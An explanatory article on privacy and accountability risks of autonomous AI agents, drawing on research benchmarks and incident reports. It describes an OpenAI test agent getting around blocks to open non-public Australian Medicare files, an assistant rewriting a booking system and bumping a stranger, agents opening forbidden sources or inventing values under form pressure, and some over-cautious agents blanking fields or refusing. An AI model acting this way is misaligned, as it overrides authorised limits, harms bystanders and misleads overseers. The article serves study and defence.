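# Privacy, audit trails and trust for AI agents that act without step-by-step commands

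## What does it mean for an agent to act without step-by-step commands?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching a mailbox, receives the result, and continues until it judges that it has met its goal. A person sets the goal and usually reads the outcome, but does not order each step in between. Those steps may include opening records, combining them, storing notes about them and sending messages. This affects privacy, because the software chooses which personal data to use, and accountability, because often nobody watches it do so.

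The older arrangement is a human command loop, in which a person orders or approves each step before the software takes it. With a command such as "Open this file", the person specifies the action and the data, and so knows what the software will read. An agent can instead be given a goal, such as "Prepare my expense report", without being told which files to use. It then has to work out which records are relevant, and may read many others to find them. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, notes in a report on agentic AI that traditional software typically follows a fixed way of solving a problem, while an agent might generate different ways of reaching the same goal.

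### The agent loop

A hypothetical office assistant can open one employee's mail, calendar, contacts and bank records. The employee has paid for a work trip to Lisbon with a personal card and asks the assistant to prepare the expense report and send it to the finance department.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. Codex also has a tool that the model uses to write down a plan and revise it as it works.

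The office assistant might begin by planning to find the dates, collect the receipts and match them to payments. It searches the calendar for "Lisbon" and gets back the whole week, including a clinic appointment on the day after the flight home. It searches the mail for receipts. It opens the bank records for those dates and finds a hotel, two taxis, a restaurant and a pharmacy. It looks up the finance officer in the contacts, writes the report and sends it. The employee, who typed one sentence to start all this, reads only a one-sentence reply saying that the report is on its way.

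The result of every tool call is added to the prompt, so the clinic appointment and the pharmacy payment are still there when the model drafts the covering email. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and that its output includes any changes it made as well as its closing message. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that is partly encrypted. The prompt alone is therefore a poor record of a long run.

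### How much of the work a person sees

Autonomy comes in degrees. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) proposed a scale for agents that work with data, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars, and *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) developed it further. The scale runs from level 0, where people do everything by hand, to level 5, where the agent would invent new methods of analysis. The office assistant could be at any of the four levels in between.

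| Level | What the office assistant does | What the employee can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | Suggests a search, which the employee runs | The search and all its results |
| 2, partial autonomy | Runs searches within a procedure the employee designed | The procedure, and the results on request |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Works out the procedure from the goal and carries it out under supervision | A plan and a finished report |
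| 4, high autonomy | Watches mail and bank records, notices unclaimed expenses and files them unasked | Possibly a notice afterwards |

The right-hand column shrinks while the amount of data involved grows. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, gives this as the central reason autonomy matters for privacy. A simple interface issues one query that the user could read, whereas a more autonomous agent writes its own queries, decides which sources to join and retrieves more data than it returns.

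Luo and colleagues saw only early forms of level 3 in February 2026 and described level 4 as a vision. Consumer products have since moved in that direction. In October, Siegler (2026) reported in *Profoundly Proactive* that Meta's personal assistant, Muse, still led the App Store six weeks after its launch. In November, Newsroom America reported that Google was giving its Gemini assistant a mode that phones businesses, analyses utility bills and completes purchases under a spending cap.

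An agent can be capable without being autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice that developers make, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle or needs consent for a consequential act. An observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The paper separates autonomy from agency, meaning an agent's capacity to act, including the tools it can use. A program that runs all day unattended but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and little agency. The office assistant has a great deal of agency even if it asks permission at every step, because it can open a bank account.

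The amount of human supervision varies in practice. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action, so the user controls every step until they change the setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by the 750th session. Across agents built on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Most turns in Claude Code were still short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

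Later figures show people delegating larger jobs. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported in June that 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had handed over at least one task that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Businesses have often been more cautious. According to The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight*, a survey of 306 practitioners found that successful teams relied on simple workflows and close supervision. Some products are thus heading toward level 4, but much office software still works at levels 1 and 2.

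### Why a filter on the answer no longer suffices

When a language model only answered questions, a company could enforce privacy in one place by checking each answer before the user saw it. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that agents remove this single enforcement point, and the office assistant illustrates each of their five reasons.

An agent that acts without step-by-step commands draws on many sources, which differ in how they protect data. A database can restrict a user to certain rows, but a spreadsheet usually has no access rules of its own, so an agent that can open it can read all of it. The agent's intermediate steps can also disclose data before it produces an answer, for example if it sends the text of a bank entry to an outside search service to identify a merchant.

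Memory carries data from one session into another. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes a scheduling assistant that stores a user's medical restriction and later uses it to propose an appointment. The user may welcome this, but a filter on the first session's answer could not have controlled it. Delegated permissions expose still more data. An assistant preparing an expense report holds the employee's own access rights, which cover years of mail and banking records, although the report needs only four days of them.

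The last reason is that protecting data makes an assistant less useful. An assistant that never reads bank records cannot leak them, but it also cannot match a receipt to a payment. Asking the employee in doubtful cases helps, but the employee then has to do some of the work they wanted to delegate.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured the leaks that a check on the final output misses. It tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and analysed 4,979 runs. Where one agent coordinated others, the final output contained data it should not have contained in 27.2% of runs. The figure rose to 68.9% when messages between agents and shared memory were also counted. A reviewer who read only the output would therefore have missed every leak in 41.7% of runs. A single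 agent working alone leaked data in 43.2% of its final outputs, so a company that switched to several agents and checked only the outputs would have recorded an improvement.

These numbers use a strict definition of a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues count any unnecessary transfer of sensitive data, even between two agents in the same system, where it may harm nobody unless someone reads the stored messages. The models are also old, but the result still shows that the answer and the run can differ widely in what they expose.

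Newer work shows that privacy violations also add up over a series of tasks, counting only data that leaves the system. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) contains 986 sequences of about six tasks each, set among a fictional user's mail, calendar and notes, and lists who is entitled to know each sensitive item. Six models without special safeguards kept to those lists in 68.1% to 89.5% of single tasks, but completed a whole sequence without a violation in only 13.0% to 52.9% of cases. Multiplication explains most of the drop. If failures were independent, a system that passes 89.5% of tasks would complete six in a row about 51% of the time (0.895⁶ ≈ 0.51), and one that passes 68.1% would do so about 10% of the time. A person checking each task might tolerate such an error rate, but over a day's work it makes a breach likely.

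Even a perfect check of each outgoing message would miss compositional leakage, in which several records together reveal a private fact that none of them reveals alone.

### The basic terms

Data minimisation requires using no more personal data than the purpose needs. El Yagoubi and colleagues give the example of an agent that schedules medical appointments, which needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. Purpose limitation forbids using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. The office assistant may read card payments to reconcile the Lisbon expenses. If it later uses the same payments to tell a manager how much the employee spends on restaurants, it violates purpose limitation, even if it opens no new record.

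Neither rule settles who may properly receive which information. Contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. The theory describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the data is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Whether the information is secret therefore doesn't determine whether sharing it is proper. *SEABench* (2026), a test environment much like the office assistant's, includes a medical appointment for which an agent may need to combine a calendar entry, an email, an insurance record and a contact. Including the same four records in a reply to an employer may be improper.

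*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether agents respect such norms in everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contains personal items. Each of the 117 scenarios specified what the agent had to share and what it had to leave out. Twelve of the 15 agents disclosed something forbidden in more than half of the scenarios. Because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios likely to make a model overshare, they use the rates to rank agents, not to estimate how often leaks happen in ordinary use.

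Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its current task needs. For the expense report, that could mean permission to read one card's transactions for four days, but not to make payments. The principle narrows the gap between an agent's authorised scope (the data sources that the user or the task allows it to use) and its reachable scope (everything it can technically open). However, permissions govern access, and the assistant may legitimately read a bank entry that it should not forward. Information-flow control restricts where data goes after the agent has read it, by labelling data and blocking labelled data from places a policy forbids.

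Two more terms, accountability and auditability, apply after an agent has acted. Accountability is the ability to determine whether the agent broke a rule and who answers for the breach. Auditability is the property of a system that lets people reconstruct its actions, check them against policy and attribute them to someone. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides auditability into five conditions and gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, and drafts and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. If the log shows that the agent queried the customer database but omits the query and the rows it returned, the company cannot establish what happened. The system is then not auditable, and the company cannot determine whether the agent broke a rule or who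 answers for it.

Even when a supervisor is present, an agent's actions need to be recorded. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of thirty experts. It notes that a supervisor may see only the final output, although the relevant events took place in an earlier tool call or a delegated subtask. According to the paper, effective oversight requires enough information to understand the situation, the power and authority to intervene, and procedures for escalating a problem and fixing it.

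### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's reliance on an agent, which shows in what the person delegates and leaves unchecked. An agent is trustworthy if its behavior, the limits on it, and the evidence for both justify that reliance. Anthropic's figures on automatic approval measure trust. They also show that experienced users interrupt the agent more often than newcomers, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic interprets as active monitoring. That interpretation is plausible for programming, where mistakes tend to show up when the code runs. But a privacy failure can go unnoticed, as when the employee learns that finance received the report but may never learn that the pharmacy payment was sent with it.

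Staab and colleagues found this pattern in a small pilot with OpenClaw, an openly available personal agent. They counted 87 privacy failures in 240 steps, and in 67 of those failures the agent had completed what the user asked. Goel and Gurevych found a similar pattern when they compared models. Claude Opus 4.7 included the required information in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked in 13.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included it in 96.6% and leaked in 98.3%. Someone who judged the two only by their finished work would have preferred Gemini, despite its much higher leak rate.

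People can also trust an agent less than it deserves and decline to use it. The ICO warns that organisations could undermine public trust if they fail to show that their agents comply with the law, and that people may then be less willing to use AI services.

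## Why do agents reach for data they were not given?

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally opened non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website with figures about the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and no person told it to go beyond the public pages. In *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, White quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who said the agent met blocks in the government's systems and then tried "alternative ways to obtain the info that it wanted".

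The agent loop partly explains why agents reach for data they were not given. The model keeps choosing actions until it determines that its goal is met, so when one route is blocked, it tends to look for another. Nothing in the loop itself checks whether the agent is allowed to use the next source.

### The Medicare incident

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline built from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, places the agent's entry into the Medicare portal at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States). The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. As an internal system, the agent lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models.

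The agent appears to have taken a limited amount of data. OpenAI's security team wrote to the Australian authorities that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The team found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted data or kept a way back in. OpenAI described the exposed material as aggregate data and file names, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*. Prime Minister Albanese said that the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information. These early assurances relied heavily on OpenAI's review of its own records. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency,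 was still investigating when Albanese spoke.

OpenAI accepted that the agent had overstepped. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said "our models took actions we did not intend". In *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response. Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, thought the effect on government systems "relatively minor" but the access itself "completely unacceptable". Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how long the company had taken to report it.

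The delay was 84 days. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but the company took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there found the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that people at the company had chosen the address because they saw the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.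 He added that OpenAI now reports such incidents immediately and has a system for intervening at once when it finds agents capable of unauthorised actions.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then held an inquiry. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but called the company's later cooperation constructive. It also found that Australia's procedures for cyber incidents worked well for malicious activity but were not designed to recognise an incident of this kind, and that officials were unsure for some time whether it was new at all. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. One is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*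 (2026) pointed out that the review created no new duty.

In the accounts of the Medicare breach published so far, the agent was still pursuing the statistics that OpenAI had asked for, but it went too far to get them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the Prime Minister's media release, which referred to "a rogue AI agent", a phrase that suggests the agent had abandoned its task. A monitor that looks for agents pursuing their own goals could easily miss an agent that oversteps while pursuing its assigned one.

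### Other incidents

A similar but smaller case occurred in Australia the same summer. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), an AI assistant asked to book gym classes modified the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. That customer had no connection with the assistant or its user. The user had not explicitly approved these actions, and the assistant could not undo them. ASD described the case as an example of a risk it had already warned about, that agents find shortcuts or loopholes which technically achieve an objective.

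In October 2026 CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, disclosed that agents under test had read personal data. This makes the Indian case more serious for privacy than the Medicare case, where OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached personal records. The organisations affected in the Indian case could not detect the access themselves, and Services Australia also learned of the access from the developer, which had the records of what its agent did. An organisation in that position depends on the developer to search those records and notify it.

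Spain's first notified breach by an AI agent looks different from the Medicare case because it was reported as an attack, so investigators can ask who sent the agent and what that person wanted. In the Medicare case, the person who set the task wanted published statistics, so looking for a culprit's motive would have told investigators little. It is more useful to ask what obstacles the agent met and what else it could reach.

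### Authorised and reachable scope

An agent's reachable scope can include sources outside its authorised scope, which it can open but is not allowed to use. This can also be true of a conventional program, but the program opens only the files named in its code. An agent chooses its sources as it works, so it could open any source it can reach, including those it is not allowed to use.

Permissions do not fully determine what data an agent can reach. OpenAI's agent could reach the non-public files because it found a way in. Services Australia had not given it an account with excessive rights. On this view, the data an agent can reach grows as the model becomes more skilled, even if nobody changes a setting, and a list of granted permissions understates it.

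Most agents don't need to break into anything, because their users have already logged in. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment published in November, studied this situation. In its example, a customer asks an agent to return a product and supplies the item's name, the purchase date and the reason for the return. The customer holds back the full order history and payment details, but both are a click away in the logged-in account. The shop's form then has a field for something the customer did not supply.

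Cheong and colleagues call this an information gap. Let L be the low-sensitivity sources that the user provides and H the more sensitive ones that the user does not, with no overlap. The authorised scope is L, and the reachable scope is L and H together. An information gap exists when the form has a field *g* that the agent cannot fill from L but can fill from H. People often skip such a field or give up on the form. An agent could do the same or ask its user, but it could also search H.

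An agent that looks for a missing value can end up disclosing other data in three stages. The first is source escalation, in which the agent opens a sensitive source to find the value. The second is context accumulation, in which everything on the opened pages enters the prompt along with the value, as the clinic appointment did when the office assistant searched a calendar for "Lisbon". An agent looking for one order number may therefore also pick up payment card details and a relative's delivery address. In the third stage, if the website displays text next to its optional fields suggesting that further details would be helpful, the agent, which now has such details, may treat the suggestion as a requirement and submit them.

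The website's operator needs no special technical tools for this. In the experiment, the operator controlled only the form fields, the help text beside them and the messages shown after submission. It planted no hidden commands, and the agent kept working on the task its user had set. Defences that look for instructions planted in a web page would therefore find nothing to block.

### How the experiment worked

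Cheong and colleagues built four tasks around invented people: a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical intake form with an insurance pre-authorisation. They ran the task websites on their own machines. Each website came in two versions with the same mandatory and optional fields. One version had neutral wording, while the other split the form into steps and added guidance that extra information might reduce follow-up or improve coordination.

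The researchers tested three browser agent frameworks: BrowserUse, the Chrome extension DoBrowser, and Agent-E, which divides the work among several agents. They paired these with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.4 Mini. DoBrowser offered only one Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT 5.4 Mini consistently refused to do the tasks under Agent-E, which left 16 pairings. Each pairing ran ten times on each of the four tasks, for 640 runs per condition.

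The conditions varied what the agent had and what its instructions said. In most of them, the user supplied a summary document written for the task, which was either complete or missing one value that the form requested. The agent could reach the more sensitive material in both cases, so comparing them isolates the effect of the missing value.

For each task, the researchers decided in advance which fields a valid submission needed. Any sensitive data disclosed beyond those fields counted as unauthorised disclosure. The over-disclosure score averages the share of sensitive categories that the agent disclosed and the same share weighted by how sensitive each category is. For example, if a task has five categories with weights of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, an agent that discloses the two most sensitive has disclosed 40% of the categories and 60% of the weight, so it scores 50%. A separate score measures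 the share of other people's details that the agent submitted, such as those of referees, fellow travellers and relatives.

Software calculated the scores by searching the submissions for known sensitive terms. On 200 runs, the two disclosure scores correlated with human judgments at 0.94 and 0.98, so faulty measurement is unlikely to explain the results.

### What the agents disclosed

When a field was missing and the wording was persuasive, over-disclosure averaged 36.2% and third-party disclosure 38.6% across the three frameworks, which is where the headline figure of about 37% comes from. That figure is an average score among completed tasks, not the percentage of runs that leaked something. The share of completed tasks with at least one unauthorised disclosure was about twice as high. The last column of this table shows that share, calculated from two rates that Cheong and colleagues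 give for each condition.

| Website wording and what the agent had | Tasks completed | Completed with no unauthorised disclosure | Completed tasks with a disclosure (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, complete summary (BrowserUse only) | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Neutral, full materials and no summary | 62.0% | 29.7% | 52% |
| Persuasive, complete summary | 59.1% | 31.1% | 47% |
| Persuasive, incomplete summary | 41.1% | 10.3% | 75% |

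The first row, the most encouraging result in the paper, shows that access alone was not enough to cause a leak. When the user supplied everything the form requested and the site did not prompt for more, the agents disclosed nothing they should not have, although they could still open the sensitive sources. All the failures in that condition were execution errors.

In the second row, the site was neutral, but the agents worked from raw task materials that mixed necessary and sensitive information, and about half of the completed tasks disclosed sensitive information. Part of this came from the medical form, where nearly every agent filled in the fields for family contacts. Some patients would want those fields filled in, but the study's rule counts this as a violation because the form did not require it. That is a strict reading of data minimisation and a reasonable one for a test, but it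 treats helpful and unwelcome disclosures alike.

The last two rows show that when the field was missing, the share of completed tasks with a disclosure rose from 47% to 75%, and the agents completed fewer tasks. In the product return, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an over-disclosure score of 0% with a complete summary and 58.1% with an incomplete one. In the medical task, GPT 5.4 opened 16.7% of the sensitive sources when it had every value and 58.3% when it lacked one.

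Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 opened most of the sensitive account pages in the product return task whether or not any information was missing. Their behavior is closer to habitual browsing than to a response to an obstacle, and supplying the user's missing information would not stop it.

Third parties fared worst in the travel and medical tasks. Under DoBrowser, agents that completed the travel booking submitted on average 96.3% of the third-party details the researchers had placed in the scenario, and those that completed the medical form submitted 93.3%. A travelling companion or relative never dealt with the website and had no chance to refuse. The user's consent, even if it could be inferred, would not cover them.

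DoBrowser also had the highest over-disclosure scores on three of the four tasks, between 66.4% and 79.2%. Cheong and colleagues attribute this to DoBrowser reading the page and acting on it in a single step, with no planning stage in which the model might compare a field with the user's request. This explanation is plausible, but the frameworks also differ in other ways, and nobody has yet tested DoBrowser with a planning stage added.

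Agent-E looks much safer on the main disclosure scores, largely because they count only completed tasks and it completed only 10% to 20%. It disclosed something about the user in 16% to 32% of all runs. On three of the four tasks, that rate is higher than its success rate, so some leaks occurred in submissions that failed. A company that judged the agent only by its completed tasks would miss those leaks.

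### Agents that invented a value

In the job application, the missing field was an email address. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, running under BrowserUse, made up a plausible address instead in every run. They submitted no sensitive content, but their success rate was zero because the invented addresses did not match the correct one.

Cheong and colleagues suggest that whether an agent invents a value or searches for one depends on the type of field. A model can make up a plausible email address from a person's name because the format is predictable, but an order number or an insurance number is hard to guess. This remains a hypothesis, because the study had only four tasks and one hard-to-guess field among them. It fits the idea that the agents were trying to get past the field in the easiest way, and that privacy played no part in the choice.

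An invented value can cause harm even if it reveals nothing. The test had a correct answer to compare it with, but a real employer's website would often accept any address in the right format. The applicant would then hear nothing, and a stranger who owns the address might receive the correspondence. Neither the applicant nor the employer would have reason to suspect the agent.

### The travel booking and the persuasive wording

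In Cheong and colleagues' travel-booking task, several models opened more sensitive sources and disclosed more when the summary was complete. This contradicts their claim that the information gap is the primary driver of disclosure.

The action records show that when a value was missing, agents such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used only the summary and the calendar and deliberately left the optional fields blank. When nothing was missing, the same models filled in the required fields, then went on to the sensitive sources and entered other people's contact details and payment information in the optional fields. Cheong and colleagues infer that the missing value had occupied the models' reasoning, and that without it the website's guidance had more influence. The records establish what the agents did, but this explanation is a guess made afterwards. A missing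 value may instead make a model more cautious about the whole form, which would be useful if developers could produce that effect deliberately.

The effect of persuasive wording by itself is visible in the runs where the agents had all the raw materials and no value was missing. In the product return task, changing the wording from neutral to persuasive raised the over-disclosure score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2.6% to 91.9% and that of GPT 5.4 from 0% to 85.8%. Both Gemini models and GPT 5.4 Mini stayed at 0%. In the travel booking task, all six models disclosed more. The persuasive wording was most effective where the optional information was closely related to the task's purpose, as a companion's details are to a trip.

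Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to continue in four of ten job applications on the persuasive site after it noticed that the materials contained sensitive personal information. No other model did this, and Sonnet did so only in that task. In the six runs it completed, its over-disclosure score was 64.2%, the highest of any model there.

These results are hard to apply to everyday forms because none of the six main conditions combines a missing field with neutral wording. That combination is probably the most common in practice, since many forms request something the user forgot to mention and few are written to coax out more. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a missing field makes matters worse on a site that presses for information. There is still no measurement of how often agents search forbidden sources when a site merely has a blank to fill. The Medicare incident is relevant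 because no website was encouraging the agent to go further, but one case can't establish a rate.

### Older tests and newer models

AgentDAM, an earlier benchmark, tests whether web agents obey data minimisation. Cheong and colleagues describe the earlier research as assuming that an agent given minimal information and access would not disclose more than it should. GapLeak tests what happens when the user shares only the minimum but the agent's surroundings make more available. An agent could do well on AgentDAM by handling the data it was given discreetly, and still do badly on GapLeak by fetching data it was not given. A developer who cites only the AgentDAM result therefore leaves out the behaviour seen in the Medicare case.

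The models tested in GapLeak were no longer the newest when the paper appeared, and its proposed defence uses a later one, GPT-5.5. Newer models may well behave differently, but nothing in the results suggests that greater ability alone will help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 completed the product return task more reliably than the Gemini models but disclosed far more while doing it. Among the later models that Goel and Gurevych compared, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked far less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that what a developer trains for matters more than the release date. But that comparison measured whether agents overshare data they are allowed to read, so it does not show whether Opus 4.7 would avoid opening a forbidden source.

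### Telling the agent to stay within bounds

Cheong and colleagues tried two instructions as a remedy. The softer one told the agent that the summary and the low-sensitivity sources should normally be enough and encouraged it to avoid the rest. The stricter one listed which sources the agent could open and which fields it could submit, and told it to leave unavailable fields blank. Both were only text in the prompt, and the agent could still open the sensitive sources.

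Under the strict instruction, agents completed 29.8% of tasks, down from either 41.1% or 52.8% (the paper gives both as the starting point). The share of all runs that were both complete and free of unauthorised disclosure rose from 10.3% without any instruction to 23.3% under the strict one.

GapLeak's detailed results imply that about 22% of the tasks completed under this instruction involved a disclosure, since 29.8% of runs succeeded and 23.3% succeeded without one (6.5 ÷ 29.8). The paper's introduction says disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks, but that figure matches the share of all runs that did not succeed without a disclosure, and in most of those the agent failed to complete the task. The instruction therefore reduced disclosure considerably, from about three-quarters of completed tasks, and its main drawback was that agents left tasks unfinished.

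Some of that drop in task success is an artefact of the scoring. When a required value exists only in a forbidden source, an agent that obeys the instruction cannot complete the form, and the test counts this as a failure. The user in the experiment never intervened, so an agent gained nothing by asking. A real assistant could stop and report that the form requires an order number. Many users would consider that the right outcome, but it would score no higher on task success than a crash.

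Other failures were real. In the travel booking task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 became so cautious that they entered placeholders such as "N/A" in required fields, and their success rate dropped to zero. In the product return task, the strict instruction raised clean successes from 21.7% to 56.7%. In the medical task, it eliminated disclosure, but the agents still opened the sensitive sources, which leaves the material in their prompts and possibly in the logs.

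### Checking the form before it leaves

Cheong and colleagues then tried submission-time verification, in which a second model, GPT-5.5, checks the completed form against the user's summary before the form reaches the website. It identifies the mandatory fields from the page and leaves them unchanged. It clears any optional field whose content it cannot derive from the summary.

In tests with three models under BrowserUse, the check lowered the average over-disclosure score from 32.4% to 1.2% and the third-party score from 43.9% to 1.4%. Task success stayed at 65.0% because the check does not alter required fields. The results make a good case for having a separate model inspect the work, since that model has no form to complete and has not seen the pages the first model opened.

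The exemption for required fields is also the check's weak point. GPT 5.4 put an employer's name and a job title, neither of which was in the summary, into a mandatory field for professional experience, and the check let both through. The agent caused this leak unprompted, but a website operator could cause one deliberately by marking more fields as mandatory, because the verifier takes its list of required fields from the operator's form. The researchers did not test the check against a site that had adapted to it.

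The check also needs a document that sets out what the user has authorised. The experiment supplied one for every task, but someone who types a single sentence to an assistant has not written one. The assistant would have to infer what the user has authorised, perhaps with the same poor judgment the check is meant to correct.

Cheong and colleagues expect that asking the user to approve the form would be of limited help, although they did not test this. By the time the agent asks for approval, it has already opened the sensitive sources and filled in the fields, and the user sees a finished form that needs only a click. Refusing stops the disclosure to the website, but the data the agent has read stays in its working context. They conclude that oversight works best when it governs which sources an agent opens during the run.

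## How does combining harmless records reveal private facts?

An agent can also reveal a private fact by combining records it has permission to read, which is called compositional leakage. For example, an employee's bank statement, calendar, contact list and search history may each be unremarkable but together show that the employee is looking for another job. Access rules do little to prevent this because they apply to one source at a time, and the agent is allowed to read each one. Lahjouji and Colaco consider compositional leakage the privacy risk most specific to agents and the one that step-by-step controls address least.

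### The mosaic effect and linked datasets

Intelligence analysts call this problem the mosaic effect. Someone who collects enough unclassified pieces of information can reconstruct classified information from them. The legal scholar David Pozen examined the idea in 2005 in connection with the US Freedom of Information Act, under which an agency may have to decide whether to release a document that looks harmless but would reveal sensitive information when combined with others.

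Datasets about people pose the same problem. A hospital might remove the names from its records but leave each patient's birth date, sex and postcode. Anyone with a second list that pairs those details with names can match the two and identify the patients. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney described this kind of linkage in a 2002 paper on k-anonymity, a defence that requires every person in a released dataset to share such details with at least k − 1 others.

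*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) restates the problem for agents as whether a person who is allowed to see records d₁ to dⱼ should also be allowed to see r = f(d₁, …, dⱼ), the result an agent produces by combining them. The administrator of a statistical database can decide in advance which functions to allow, such as averages over large groups, but an agent's f is a neural network whose behaviour nobody has formally specified. The agent may pick the records as it works, and the person who receives r may not know which ones it used. The paper calls the general problem unsolved. It also cites a 2026 experiment in which Li showed that agents could link anonymised interviews to particular people using only web searches they had permission to run.

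### How weak clues add up

Evidence can build quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company has 20,000 employees and 5% of them are seeking another job. An assistant looks for three clues: a lunch with a recruiter, a search about non-compete clauses and a recently edited CV. Each clue is four times as common among job seekers (40%) as among other employees (10%). Suppose also that the clues are independent within each group.

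| Clues found | Job seekers who fit | Others who fit | Probability of a job search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5% |
| One | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| Two | 160 | 190 | 46% |
| Three | 64 | 19 | 77% |

Bayes' rule gives the same figures. Each clue multiplies the odds by four, so they rise from 1:19 to 4:19, then 16:19, then 64:19, which is a probability of 64/83.

A filter that checked each record separately and blocked any that made a job search more likely than not would let all three through, because each clue alone raises the probability to only 17%. The last row also shows that 19 of the 83 employees who fit all three clues are not looking for a job. A report that named all 83 would be wrong about almost a quarter of them, and the mistake could damage those employees' careers.

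Real clues are often less independent than these. A restaurant charge and a calendar entry for the same lunch give nearly the same information, so an agent that treated them as independent clues would be too confident.

Records can also reveal private facts more abruptly, when one changes what another means. A record of lunch with "Jason M." doesn't suggest a job search until a contact card identifies him as a recruiter. A shared name or code links such records and makes a previously unsupported conclusion plausible.

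### What TOP-Bench tested

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TOP-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often agents doing ordinary work disclose private facts inferred by combining harmless records. The current version covers newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

A task belongs in TOP-Bench if it meets three conditions. The conclusion must be sensitive, such as a health problem or an intention to change jobs. No single tool result may support that conclusion with high confidence. Some combination of two or more results must support it with high confidence. If high confidence meant 75%, the invented job search above would qualify, since it takes all three clues to pass 75%.

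The paper gives an example in which nobody attacks the system and every tool works as intended. A user asks an assistant to process a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor and a search for "non-compete validity". It infers that the user may be looking for a job at the competitor and says so in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

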